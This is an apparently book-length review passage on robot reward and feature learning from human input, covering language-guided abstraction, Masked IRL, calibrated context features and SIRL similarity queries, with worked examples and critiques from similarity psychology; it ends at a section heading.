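Instructions rarely mention everything a person wants. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who asks a robot to throw away a can and, without saying so, also wants it to avoid electronics. From the instruction alone, a language model would not list the laptop on the floor as a relevant object.

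Their robot looks for behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain by searching for two demonstrations whose reduced images are identical but whose movements clearly differ. For example, if the person guided the robot straight past a shirt but around a drill, something outside the list must have mattered. The robot describes both scenes to GPT-4, which proposes preferences that could explain the difference and gives each a probability. If one proposal is clearly the most probable, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person.

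The robot decides whether to ask by computing the entropy of the probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.39 for four equally likely explanations and 0.33 for two explanations at 90 and 10 per cent. The researchers set the threshold at 1.0, so the robot would ask in the first case and act on its best guess in the second.

They first tested preferences that most people share, such as avoiding a hot stove or a knife. In most of the nine scenarios, the robot did better than with the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. Each test used only five starting scenes, so the results varied a lot. After a demonstration that avoided a drill, the real robot also avoided a laptop.

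That last result shows how a language model's general knowledge can both help and mislead a robot. A drill is an electrical device, but it is also sharp, heavy and easy to trip over. Any of these properties could explain a single detour around it, and the language model chooses between them by how plausible each explanation sounds. If the person had meant "avoid sharp tools", the robot would have learned to avoid laptops unnecessarily and might have walked over a pair of scissors. The robot asks only when the model is uncertain, so nobody checks a wrong guess that the model is confident in.

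Peng and colleagues then studied personal preferences, such as a favourite food or dish. GPT-4's probabilities were significantly more spread out for these (p = 0.005), as the method requires. Twelve participants described their preferences in their own words. The resulting robots did better than those that relied on the instruction alone, and participants found describing a preference much less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of features (p < 0.001 for both). The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, and the more useful finding is that participants could put their preferences into words.

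A related paper by Peng, Bobu and others, presented at a robotics conference later in 2024, also uses contrast. According to Hwang and colleagues, it shows that comparing a demonstration with what the robot would normally have done helps to recover the person's intent. Its language model writes new features as computer code, as well as selecting features.

### Masking irrelevant parts of the state

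Hwang and colleagues apply selection to reward learning in Masked IRL. Their robot passes a mug to a person across a table with a laptop on it. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the tabletop. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask marks the positions of the hand and laptop as relevant and the other 13 numbers as irrelevant.

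The simplest way to use the mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward network can never learn about the laptop. Masked IRL instead leaves all the numbers in place and relies on its penalty for reacting to irrelevant ones:

masking loss = sum over states and irrelevant numbers of |reward after changing that number − reward before|

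total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

Suppose the network gives a state a reward of −2.0, and changing the person's position raises it to −1.4. The instruction concerned only the laptop, so this difference adds 0.6 to the masking loss. Over many such changes, the network learns to ignore where the person is. If the mask is wrong, the demonstrations can still counteract this penalty. In simulations, the penalty worked with both perfect masks and the language model's masks, while setting the masked numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's, particularly as the number of demonstrations grew.

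A mask rules out some spurious correlations but not all, because it selects inputs, and one input can be part of several features. For example, the mask keeps the hand's position because it is relevant to avoiding the laptop. That position includes the hand's height, so the network may still confuse avoiding the laptop with staying low.

Instructions can also be ambiguous, as when Ana says only "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues give the language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, then ask which complete instruction would explain the difference. Over five rounds, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The scene had three possible objects, and each test concerned only one.

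The table shows how well the masks matched the true ones. Precision is the share of the numbers a mask marked as relevant that were actually relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

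With a clear instruction, the masks never left out anything relevant, though about a fifth of what they kept was irrelevant. Keeping too much is the better error, because an unnecessary number only leaves room for a spurious correlation, while a missing one makes training penalise the robot for responding to something the person cares about. Clarification made the masks more precise but didn't improve recall, which fell by an amount small enough to be chance. This is possibly because the language model usually settles on a single interpretation, and when that interpretation is wrong, the mask leaves out the right object.

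On unseen preferences, a robot trained with clarified instructions and masks judged trajectories correctly 21.4 per cent more often than one trained on ambiguous instructions without masks. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of the five rounds.

In a test on real movements, two experts guided a robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Compared with an earlier language-based method, regret was 44.8 per cent lower with the language model's masks and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks. Mistakes in the language model's masks therefore raised regret by about a third.

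### When a known feature matters

A mask marks the laptop as relevant or irrelevant for a whole instruction, but Ana's preference may depend on the situation. She minds a full mug over her laptop and doesn't mind an empty one. A robot with a single weight for closeness to the laptop has to treat both mugs alike. It could learn a separate reward for each situation, but would then have to relearn everything that stayed the same.

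Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that context usually changes how much a feature matters rather than what the person values. When a stove heats up, the distance between the stove and the robot's hand still means the same thing, and the owner values safety as much as before, but the distance now matters more for safety.

They represent this with a calibrated feature, which takes an ordinary feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value:

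adjusted value = g(ordinary feature, state)

reward = weighted sum of the adjusted values

For example, let closeness to the laptop run from 0 to 1, and let the adjusted value be closeness multiplied by how full the mug is. With Ana's weight of −20, a mug directly above the laptop loses no points if it is empty, 10 if it is half full and 20 if it is full. Her weight and the meaning of closeness stay the same throughout. (In the paper, high values mean that the robot respects the feature well, so the signs are reversed.) Multiplication is the simplest case. The function g is a neural network, so it could also learn that a hotter stove needs a wider margin.

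A calibrated feature can also handle the earlier case of someone who minds coffee only when it is both high and over the laptop, which a weighted sum cannot represent. The network for height receives the full state, so it can learn to make height matter more near the laptop.

To learn g, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature. Ana might compare an empty mug 5 centimetres from the laptop with a full mug at the same distance, and choose the empty one. She can also answer that there is no difference, for instance when the hand is closer to the stove in one state but the stove is off in both. Such answers teach the robot when a feature should have no effect, and they count ten times as much as the others in training. As in FERL, the person teaches one feature at a time and the robot learns the feature weights afterwards, here from ordinary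 preference queries.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested this with simulated people and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The robot had to work out which two of the state's 23 numbers determined the context, such as the stove's heat and how full the cup was. The researchers compared their method with networks that learned a shared representation from 1 to 50 different training preferences. They then taught both methods ten new rewards.

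With 5 to 10 preference queries per reward, calibrated features were up to 15 per cent more accurate. The researchers also report that these features needed a tenth as many queries to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was largest when only one feature depended on context, but that comparison favoured their method because it used all 100 of its training questions on the right feature, whereas the network with 50 training preferences had two questions for each preference. When all three features depended on context and each method had 300 questions, calibrated features still did better, but by a smaller margin.

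Some of the learned functions still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, although distance should have had no effect. With a full cup, the laptop feature rated almost the whole table as unsafe. The researchers blame these errors on random sampling, which produces few questions about the small regions where a feature changes quickly. They suggest that feature traces might fill these gaps.

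Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. They answered 100 questions for each feature, then inspected four unlabelled models, trained on 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, and rated how well each matched their preferences. All the trained models scored significantly higher than the untrained one. Ratings rose significantly between 25 and 50 answers, then levelled off. Participants judged displays of the learned functions rather than a robot's behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would have acted as they wished.

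Someone had already written the robot's functions for distance to the stove and to the person. Calibration doesn't define these underlying features.

### What pretrained models already supply

Most of this teaching may be unnecessary if language models can already identify what people care about. They do seem able to identify which objects usually matter. With clear instructions, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant number, and GPT-4's lists worked about as well as lists that people had corrected. Without this information, the extension from drills to laptops would have taken several demonstrations. Models newer than GPT-4o may leave fewer irrelevant numbers in their masks.

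These successes come from scenes where common sense is a good guide. The masking experiments generated every preference from five features, such as distance from the table and the angle of the mug, and used instructions written to match. The language model had to connect the word "laptop" with the laptop's coordinates, but it did not have to propose a feature that nobody had mentioned. A more demanding test, which none of these studies ran, would compare a model's list of features with what many people say they consider in a task.

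Identifying a feature that matters also doesn't provide a way to measure it. A language model can suggest that coffee should stay away from laptops, but its training doesn't include Ana's limit of 30 centimetres. In Masked IRL, the reward network still learns from demonstrations how reward changes with distance. Language models that write features as code, as in *ELEMENTAL*, propose a complete function, but numbers like Ana's limit are guesses that the person's input then has to correct.

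Personal differences are the strongest evidence against relying on pretrained models alone. In the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, six of the 12 participants shared a general preference about sharp utensils near people, and the other six had five different variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and five each had their own variation. Correctly guessing the most common preference would still have been somewhat wrong for nearly half the participants. Common preferences are still a good starting point, and the researchers suggest following them with personal teaching.

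General knowledge cannot reveal one person's favourite food, so a better model helps here only if it detects that it needs to ask. Bobu continues to combine language with other input from people. Her website lists a 2026 paper on learning rewards from language and physical corrections together, and another on when a language model should ask for clarification instead of acting.

Asking in words works only if the person can answer in words. Peng and colleagues assume that language can describe each feature and that software can pick it out in an image, but they note that this may fail for features such as relative position. Ana can say "keep away from my laptop", but she may not be able to describe which movements of the arm make her uneasy, even if she recognises them when she sees them.

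## Similarity queries: learning a representation from what people find alike

If Ana recognises an unsettling movement when she sees it but can't describe it, she has no feature to name, label or trace. She can still judge which movements resemble each other. *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgements to teach the robot a whole representation at once, because people can't always break down what they care about into parts they can teach separately.

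The idea is that two movements are alike if everything that matters about them is alike, even if the arm's joints move quite differently, and unlike if any one of those things differs. With enough judgements, the robot should be able to learn what to keep in its representation and what to discard.

Bobu and colleagues also want a representation that remains useful when preferences change. The robot should sometimes carry a favourite mug low in case it slips, but stay well above the table when steam from a hot meal interferes with its sensors. It should keep a full mug far from the laptop, but can put an espresso next to it to leave the rest of the table free. The reward changes each time, sometimes for reasons the robot can't observe, such as which mug is the favourite. Height and closeness to the laptop matter throughout, so the robot should have to learn them only once.

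### Which two are most alike?

In a similarity query, the person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Suppose the arm, carrying coffee, passes 40 centimetres to the left of Ana's laptop on path P, 40 centimetres to the right on path Q, and directly over the laptop on path R, all at the same height. If the robot compared only the positions of its hand, it would find P and Q the least alike pair, because R runs between them. Ana picks P and Q as the most alike because neither takes the coffee over her laptop.

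Asking someone whether two paths are alike would be simpler, but everything is alike to some degree, so they would need a threshold. Two people who perceive exactly the same differences could set that threshold differently. Bobu and colleagues cite older research showing that people are better at relative judgements than at yes-or-no or numerical ones.

Rating scales have the same problem, according to *VICE* (2022), which studies how people represent everyday objects. In a small test for *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), eight annotators compared photographs of people in several ways and agreed least when rating pairs on a three-point scale, partly because they used the scale differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that people can also pick from three items without knowing how similar two things seem to them.

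Another possibility is to fix one trajectory as a reference and ask which of the other two is closer to it. *VICE* raises the concern that a striking reference may determine which feature people attend to. If the reference trajectory carries the mug nearly upside down, Ana will probably compare the others by tilt alone. Without a reference, she has to compare all three pairs, and it is harder to judge them all by a single feature. This argument is plausible, but *VICE* offers it as speculation.

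Three trajectories are also few enough to compare quickly. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) argues that people comparing only two would have to say exactly how similar the two are, and that larger sets take longer to judge. In its queries, people pick both the most similar pair and the most different pair, which ranks all three pairs. That answer can contain up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with 1.6 bits for Ana's choice of one pair and 1 bit for a preference query.

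Each answer depends on the third trajectory. If R also avoided the laptop but tipped the mug, Ana would still pair P with Q, though for a different reason. If R were an exact copy of P, she would pair P with R and leave Q out. The robot therefore needs many queries that show the same kinds of movement alongside different trajectories.

### From answers to an embedding

A neural network takes in a whole trajectory and outputs an embedding, which in these experiments has six numbers. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings:

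d(P, Q) = sum over dimensions of (value for P − value for Q)²

Training moves the embeddings until these distances agree with the person's answers. It uses the triplet loss, which takes one trajectory as an anchor and compares its distance to a similar trajectory with its distance to a different one:

triplet loss (anchor, similar, different) = max(d(anchor, similar) − d(anchor, different) + margin, 0)

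The loss is zero only if the different trajectory is further from the anchor than the similar one by at least the margin. But Ana's answer doesn't single out an anchor. When she says that P and Q are the most alike, she implies both that P is more like Q than R and that Q is more like P than R. *Learning Nearest Neighbor Graphs from Noisy Distance Samples* (2019) derives the same pair of judgements from questions about photographs of shoes. Bobu and colleagues therefore add two terms, with P and Q taking turns as the anchor:

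loss for the query = triplet loss (P, Q, R) + triplet loss (Q, P, R)

For simplicity, suppose the embedding has two dimensions and the network currently places P at (0, 0), Q at (0.2, 0.4) and R at (0.5, −0.5). The distance is 0.2 between P and Q, 0.5 between P and R, and 0.9 between Q and R. With a margin of 0.5:

- With P as the anchor, the loss is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2.
- With Q as the anchor, 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 comes to −0.2, so the loss is 0.

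The total loss is 0.2. The network already has the distances in the right order, but R is still too close to P. If training moves R to (0.6, −0.6), its distances to P and Q become 0.72 and 1.16, and the loss falls to zero. With Q as the only anchor, the loss would have been zero from the start, and training would not have moved R.

The margin also prevents the trivial solution of putting every trajectory at the same point. Without a margin, all the distances and the loss would then be zero. With a margin of 0.5, this solution would add 1 to the loss for each query, so the network has to spread the trajectories out.

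Wang and colleagues use a smoother alternative to the triplet loss. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to similarities instead of rewards, so the model predicts the probability that a person will call one pair more alike than another. They report better results with this than with a margin, but their goal was to produce a varied set of walking styles for simulated robots, not to learn a reward. They trained on 25,000 triples, which a computer labeled without error. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), which appeared at almost the same time, uses the triplet loss for the same purpose.

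The SIRL network receives the whole trajectory, so it could in principle learn features that feature traces can't teach, such as the arm's speed or the order of its actions. Bobu and colleagues didn't test such features. Their network also requires all trajectories to have the same length, though they suggest a different design that would remove this restriction.

### One embedding for several people

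Once the robot has an embedding, it learns a reward from ordinary preference queries. The reward network takes in the embedding instead of the raw trajectory, and training uses the Bradley-Terry formula as before. The embedding stays fixed during training. When a new person arrives, or the same person wants something different, the robot trains a new reward network on the same embedding. This arrangement is common in work on robot preferences. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes rewards built on hand-made features, several kinds of learned embedding, or representations from contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes the triplet loss.

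The dimensions of the embedding need not correspond to height or to the laptop. Suppose training produces two dimensions, u, which happens to equal the height total plus the laptop total, and v, which equals the height total minus the laptop total. Neither is a feature that Ana or Ben would name. But Ana's weights of −10 for height and −20 for the laptop are equivalent to −15 for u and 5 for v, and Ben's swapped weights are equivalent to −15 for u and −5 for v. The two paths from the first example get the same rewards as before:

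| | u | v | Ana's reward (−15u + 5v) | Ben's reward (−15u − 5v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (over the laptop) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | −10 | −11 |
| Path B (round it, over the books) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | −6 | −12 |

Similarity queries can't reveal that u and v are mixtures of height and closeness. Every squared distance in u and v is exactly twice the corresponding squared distance in height and closeness, so the same pair is always the most alike. This doesn't matter for learning rewards, but Ana can't check what the robot has learned by inspecting the laptop feature separately, as she could with FERL.

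Other methods also learn a representation that several rewards can share. In multi-task learning, a robot trains on preference queries from many people and keeps the network layers that all their rewards have in common. But an answer to a preference query depends on what one person wants at the time. If none of these people minds a tilted mug, their answers don't train the shared layers to represent tilt, and the robot has to start again when it meets someone who does mind. Bobu and colleagues argue that similarity answers draw on everything a person might care about across tasks. This assumes that people judge similarity without thinking of a particular preference.

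### Who decides what counts as similar

Computer vision researchers used contrastive learning long before roboticists asked people to compare trajectories. The self-supervised version doesn't require people to judge similarity. The computer alters an image and trains a network to place the original and the altered copy close together and other images further away. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) alters images by random cropping, mirroring, changing the colours and blurring. The computer can produce as many similar pairs as it needs, so the method works with enormous collections of images.

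The designer still defines similarity through the choice of alterations. A network trained to treat an image and a recoloured copy as the same learns to ignore colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, observe that such a network can do badly when a later task depends on colour, such as telling red cars from yellow ones. Cropping would be a worse choice in Ana's kitchen, because crops in the 2020 framework can be as small as 8 per cent of the picture and could easily remove the laptop. The network would then learn to place a scene with a laptop close to one without it.

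Xiao and colleagues reduced the problem by learning several embeddings, each of which stays sensitive to one of the alterations, and got the best results by combining them. A later task can then use colour or ignore it. But the choice is still limited to the alterations the designer thought of, and no standard image alteration corresponds to "closer to the laptop, everything else equal".

In SIRL, the person's answers define similarity. Each triplet therefore takes much more effort to collect, so it may be sensible to combine the two approaches. Mattson and Brown (2023) did this for swarms of simple simulated robots in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*. They first trained a network on images of the swarm's paths, treating rotated and cropped copies of an image as similar to the original. This is reasonable because a circling swarm is doing the same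 thing when viewed from any angle. They then refined the embedding with a small number of human judgements.

Bobu and colleagues also consider the approaches complementary. Self-supervised learning could use an expert's rules to remove many irrelevant details, and similarity queries could then refine the result. However, the self-supervised method they tested learns by reconstructing its input, and they didn't test a contrastive method with designer-made alterations.

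### Two simulated robots

The researchers tested SIRL in two simulated environments where they knew the true features. In one, a robot carries a cup between opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid that contains two obstacles and a laptop. The input has 19 numbers: two coordinates for each of nine positions, and the cup's angle at the end. The simulated person cares about that angle and the robot's distance to each of the three objects. If the robot moves one square at a time, there are only 70 possible routes, which with seven possible angles gives 490 trajectories.

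In the other, much harder environment, a JACO arm moves over a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. Each trajectory has 21 states, and each state has 97 numbers for the positions and orientations of the joints and objects, which makes 2,037 inputs. The researchers generated trajectories by finding the shortest path between random start and end positions and then bending it at up to three points. The four true features are height above the table, how upright the hand is, distance from the laptop and distance from the person.

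The simulated person answered each similarity query by calculating the four features for each trajectory and choosing the two trajectories whose features were closest. It answered each preference query by choosing the trajectory with the higher reward, a weighted sum of the same features. It didn't make mistakes, and it measured similarity as a distance between features, as SIRL assumes people do.

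Bobu and colleagues compared embeddings pretrained on different data. The number of queries, N, ranged from 100 to 1,000.

| Embedding | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| SIRL | N similarity queries, with or without reconstruction training first |
| Reconstruction (a variational autoencoder) | Trajectories only; the network compresses each one and then tries to rebuild it |
| One user | N preference queries to an imaginary user who gives all features equal weight |
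| Many users | N preference queries shared among 10 or 50 simulated users |
| Random | Nothing; the network keeps its random starting values |

They used two measures. The first, feature prediction error, tests whether the embedding contains the true features in an accessible form. They froze the embedding, fit a weighted sum of its six numbers to each true feature on 80 per cent of a set of trajectories, and calculated the average squared error on the rest. The embedding with u and v would have an error of zero, because height is half of u plus half of v. The measure detects missing information better than spurious information, because adding something irrelevant to an embedding that contains the true features would not worsen its score.

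Test preference accuracy measures how useful the embedding is for learning rewards. The researchers chose 20 new preferences at random and trained a reward network for each, using between 10 and 190 preference queries. They calculated how often each network predicted the simulated person's choice between two trajectories it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time. For every method except SIRL, they let the embedding change while the reward network trained, because those methods did better that way.

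In the grid world, SIRL had a lower feature prediction error than every alternative. It also learned similarities that positions alone don't show. In a simplified version with only the laptop and the cup's angle, paths that stayed far from the laptop with the cup on its side were close together in the learned representation, even when their routes differed. A path near the laptop with a tilted cup was far from paths that took almost the same route but stayed further from the laptop and kept the cup upright.

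SIRL also had the lowest feature prediction error on the arm once it had enough queries, and 1,000 queries gave it the best preference accuracy in both environments. In the grid world, 100 queries worked about as well as 1,000, but on the arm 100 were too few. There, SIRL without reconstruction training was no more accurate than chance, because its poor embedding was frozen and the preference queries couldn't correct it. With reconstruction training, it did no better than reconstruction alone.

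The difference is unsurprising, because the arm's embedding network has about three million parameters and 100 answers can't determine them. Reconstruction training, which might have given the network a head start, helped preference learning in the grid world but hurt it on the arm once there were enough queries. Reconstruction trains a network to keep whatever helps rebuild 2,037 numbers, most of which describe joints and rotations that move together and don't matter to the person.

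### Why a random network was hard to beat

A random network was often a better starting point than one trained on preference queries. In the accuracy test, the random network could change along with the reward network, which amounts to learning each reward directly from raw trajectories with no earlier training. Bobu and colleagues suggest that training on other people's preferences teaches the network spurious correlations, and that starting with these is worse than starting untrained.

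For example, the imaginary user with equal weights has a reward equal to the sum of the four features, so the network needs to keep only that sum. A path with 0.6 for height and 0.1 for tilt gets the same reward as one with 0.1 for height and 0.6 for tilt, if their other two features match. A network that treats the two paths as identical can still predict all her choices, but it would be of little use to someone who cares only about tilt.

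Adding users should help, but when the total number of queries is fixed, each user answers fewer. With 1,000 queries, 10 users answer 100 each and 50 users answer 20 each. In the grid world, 10 users gave a lower feature prediction error than either one or 50, and 50 did worse than the random network. On the arm, adding users did not steadily help. This approach therefore requires choosing the number of users, whereas SIRL avoids the problem because its queries don't depend on any one user's reward.

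A random network also did well in a later study with a different robot. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) tested embeddings of robot head movements by using them to predict people's choices. A random network tied with the best two methods and was more accurate than two networks trained by reconstruction and one large pretrained network. It did less well for videos and sounds.

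The random network also received far less input in the SIRL experiments. It used at most 190 preference answers to learn one reward, while SIRL used up to 1,000 similarity answers in addition to its preference answers. The experiments don't rule out that 1,000 more preference queries would have worked better for a person who wanted a single reward that never changed. SIRL's similarity queries are easier to justify when many rewards share the embedding. Spread across the 20 test preferences, the 1,000 similarity answers come to 50 per preference.

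SIRL's rewards were better at ranking the trajectories in the test, but neither measure involved having a robot plan a motion to maximise those rewards. The accurate rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments failed at that step.

### Ten people and a simulated arm

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 10 people, aged 20 to 28, from their campus. Most had a technical background. The researchers kept the simulated arm but removed the person from the scene and reduced the features to two, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Participants watched trajectories on a screen, where they could rotate the view, replay each motion and see its path drawn as a line.

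The researchers first explained the two features and gave examples of preferences someone might have. After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries. The researchers then gave each participant a scenario with a particular preference. In one, there is smoke in the kitchen and the mug is empty, so the robot should stay high above the table and close to the laptop. The participants each answered 100 preference queries with their scenario in mind.

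SIRL trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it only with a random network, the best realistic alternative in the simulations. SIRL's embedding predicted the true features about twice as well (p < 0.0001). Real people's answers therefore contained usable information about the features, even though the participants had never done the task before.

For preference accuracy, the researchers trained each participant's reward on 70 of their answers and tested it on the other 30, repeating this with 50 different splits. They also tested two variations:

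| Similarity answers for the embedding | Preference answers | Effect of using SIRL instead of a random network |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 participants | The same participants | F(1,18) = 6.02, p = 0.025 |
| Nine participants | The tenth, for each participant in turn | F(1,18) = 4.75, p = 0.043 |
| All 10 participants | Simulated, for 10 rewards | F(1,18) = 16.11, p < 0.001 |

SIRL was more accurate in all three cases, but the gain was much smaller than in the simulations. With the participants' own preferences, the choice of method accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. The first two p-values weren't far below 0.05, and there were only 10 participants. The F value was larger with simulated preferences, so mistakes in people's preference answers may have hidden some of the benefit.

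The second row matters most for everyday use. An embedding trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth person, who had contributed none. A manufacturer could therefore collect similarity answers from many people and sell robots that need only a few preference queries from each owner. Pooling makes sense if people share a representation of the task, as *VICE* notes about similar studies of objects. The participants in this study probably did, because the researchers had just explained the same two features to all of them.

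That explanation also limits what the study can show about the problem that motivated SIRL: people can't always list what they care about. The participants didn't have to, because the researchers had already listed it for them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they almost engineered the participants' internal representation. They would like to repeat the study with people who already live with a robot and have their own everyday reasons for caring how it moves.

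Six participants had a preference that involved both features. SIRL was slightly more accurate for them than for the whole group, which the researchers take as a hint that the embedding had mixed height with distance from the laptop. This mixing does little harm when the reward depends on both features, but it is a problem for someone who cares only about height if the embedding cannot separate them.

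### Hard questions and the cost of answering them

Some participants reported that how similar two trajectories looked depended on the viewing angle. Others found it hard to weigh one feature against another. Suppose P and Q are equally high, Q and R are equally far from the laptop, and nothing else matches. Ana then has to decide whether height or distance from the laptop matters more, so the query comes close to asking for her preference. Bobu and colleagues recognise that similarity queries, like preference queries, become harder when several important features change at once.

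The researchers suggest that the robot could build its representation gradually and use its current estimate to choose queries that isolate one feature. Participants also took longer over some queries than others, so a robot could give slow answers less weight. The researchers tested neither idea. They used random triplets, and choosing queries more carefully might reduce the hundreds of answers the method needs. They consider this number acceptable for an embedding that serves many people and tasks, but expect it to become a problem with more complex robots.

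Other kinds of question produce more triplets for the same effort. *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (2014), a study of paid online annotation, shows people a grid of images and asks them to mark the few most similar to a given one. Marking four images out of 12 yields 4 × 8 = 32 triplets from one screen. The grid works for images because people can take in a dozen at a glance, whereas they have to watch a trajectory from start to finish, often more than once.

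Mattson and Brown instead ask a person to sort each swarm behaviour into a group, such as milling in a circle, or to start a new group. If someone sorts 30 behaviours into three groups of 10, the 135 pairs within groups, each with 20 outsiders, give 2,700 triplets. The same 30 behaviours would fill only 10 separate similarity queries. Sorting suits swarms, whose behaviours fall into distinct types. It is less suitable for an arm that can pass a laptop at any distance, because two paths in the same group could still differ in ways that matter.

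Dennler and colleagues object to giving people similarity questions as an extra task. People want to adjust their robot, and they may lose interest in a long series of questions that does not visibly help them do this. The researchers instead took triplets from what people did anyway while customising a small wheeled robot called Kuri. Twenty-five participants chose videos, sounds and head movements that the robot could use to signal, for example, that it was searching for something. They looked through up to 100 options at a time and tried the promising ones on the robot.

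The method treats the options a person tried as similar to each other, and likewise the options they ignored. Each triplet contains two options from one set and one from the other, and the network trains on the same two-sided triplet loss as SIRL. If someone sees four options and tries two, this gives four triplets. Participants tried about 73 options each, at an average of nine seconds per option. Choosing a favourite from three took them 27 seconds.

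These triplets are easy to collect but crude. Two sounds that someone ignored may have nothing in common, and participants sometimes tried an option just to find out what the robot could do. Even so, when 42 new people ranked signals, embeddings that used these triplets predicted their choices best for videos and sounds, and tied with the random network for head movements. Nobody had told either group what to care about, so these results provide evidence from people's own preferences, which the SIRL study could not. Dennler and colleagues didn't compare their method directly with similarity queries, and they suggest using the two together.

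Head movements are also a clear example of why human input is necessary. A fearful gesture and an excited one can involve nearly the same joint angles, so a network that learns by reconstruction places them close together, even though people watching the robot would interpret them in opposite ways.

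## What a similarity judgement reveals

SIRL's experiments suggest that similarity answers can help a robot learn rewards. Whether they would help in an ordinary kitchen depends on three premises:

- Two behaviours look alike to a person if and only if the features that matter to them are alike.
- The answer doesn't depend on what the person currently prefers.
- Enough answers determine the representation.

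Bobu and colleagues explicitly state the "if and only if" and describe the queries as preference-agnostic. They implicitly assume the last premise by training an embedding on the answers. They designed their simulated person to satisfy the first two premises, so only real people's answers can test those two.

### When movements look alike

The "if and only if" can fail in two ways. Ana might judge two movements to be different because one curves left and the other right, although she doesn't care which side the arm takes. The embedding then keeps a spurious detail. Or two movements might look the same to her although one brings the arm's elbow near a candle she hasn't noticed. The embedding then loses a feature she would care about. Losing a feature is worse because SIRL freezes the embedding before it learns rewards, so the reward network can't recover a missing feature, though it can learn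 to ignore an unnecessary detail.

Bobu and colleagues also say that behaviours are different if even one important feature differs. Ana can rarely answer by applying this rule strictly, because three random arm movements nearly always differ in both height and distance from the laptop. She has to judge how much they differ, so she needs some way to combine the features.

Philosophers and psychologists have long doubted that people combine features consistently when they judge similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a claim of similarity means little until someone specifies which properties count and how much. At an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passenger by destination. Chiappe's *Similarity, relevance, and the comparison process* (1998) explains that if relevance changes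 with the context and people's goals, similarity is too unstable to account for how they form categories or analogies.

*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) discusses a related argument, made earlier by Murphy and Medin, that similarity is at least as much a result of how people organise their concepts as a cause of it. Most of the explanation lies in which attributes people select. That is a problem for a theory that explains concepts by similarity, but not for SIRL, which uses Ana's answers to infer which attributes she selected and so depends on similarity being a result of that selection.

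Goodman's objection still applies to the occasion on which Ana makes her comparisons. She selects attributes while comparing animations on a screen, where no coffee can spill. If she would select different ones at home, the robot learns the wrong representation, just as an airline couldn't learn where to send bags from the pilot's comparisons of their weight.

Amos Tversky raised two more specific objections in *Features of Similarity* (1977), the first being that similarity can be asymmetric. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. SIRL mostly avoids this because people answer its query by choosing a pair of trajectories, without treating either as the standard of comparison. But the training loss turns each choice into two directional comparisons, one with each trajectory of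 the pair as the standard.

Suppose Ana would rate P's similarity to Q at 9 out of 10, but Q's similarity to P at only 5. She would rate Q's similarity to R at 6 and R's to Q at 4, and she finds P and R unlike in both directions. P and Q have the highest average rating, so she picks them as the most similar pair. The loss then trains the network to place Q closer to P than to R, even though she would rate Q as more similar to R. This conflict requires a strong asymmetry and a close decision, so it is probably a minor source of error.

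Tversky's other objection, that context changes which features people notice, affects SIRL more. When he asked people which country was most similar to Austria, they tended to choose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other options were Sweden and Norway.

Normally, the third trajectory in a query affects only what P and Q compete with, which does no harm. Tversky's effect would change how similar P and Q themselves seem, and then Ana's answers can contradict one another:

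- Among P, Q and R, she picks P and Q, so P is closer to Q than to R.
- Among P, R and S, she picks P and R, so P is closer to R than to S.
- Among P, Q and S, she picks P and S, so P is closer to S than to Q.

No embedding can satisfy all three answers, however many dimensions it has. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) notes that even a person's consistent answers may not fit perfectly into a chosen number of dimensions, so the usual aim is to satisfy as many as possible. SIRL has to make the same compromise. Bobu and colleagues didn't measure how often their participants' answers conflicted, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the user study and the simulations comes from context.

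### When an answer reveals a preference

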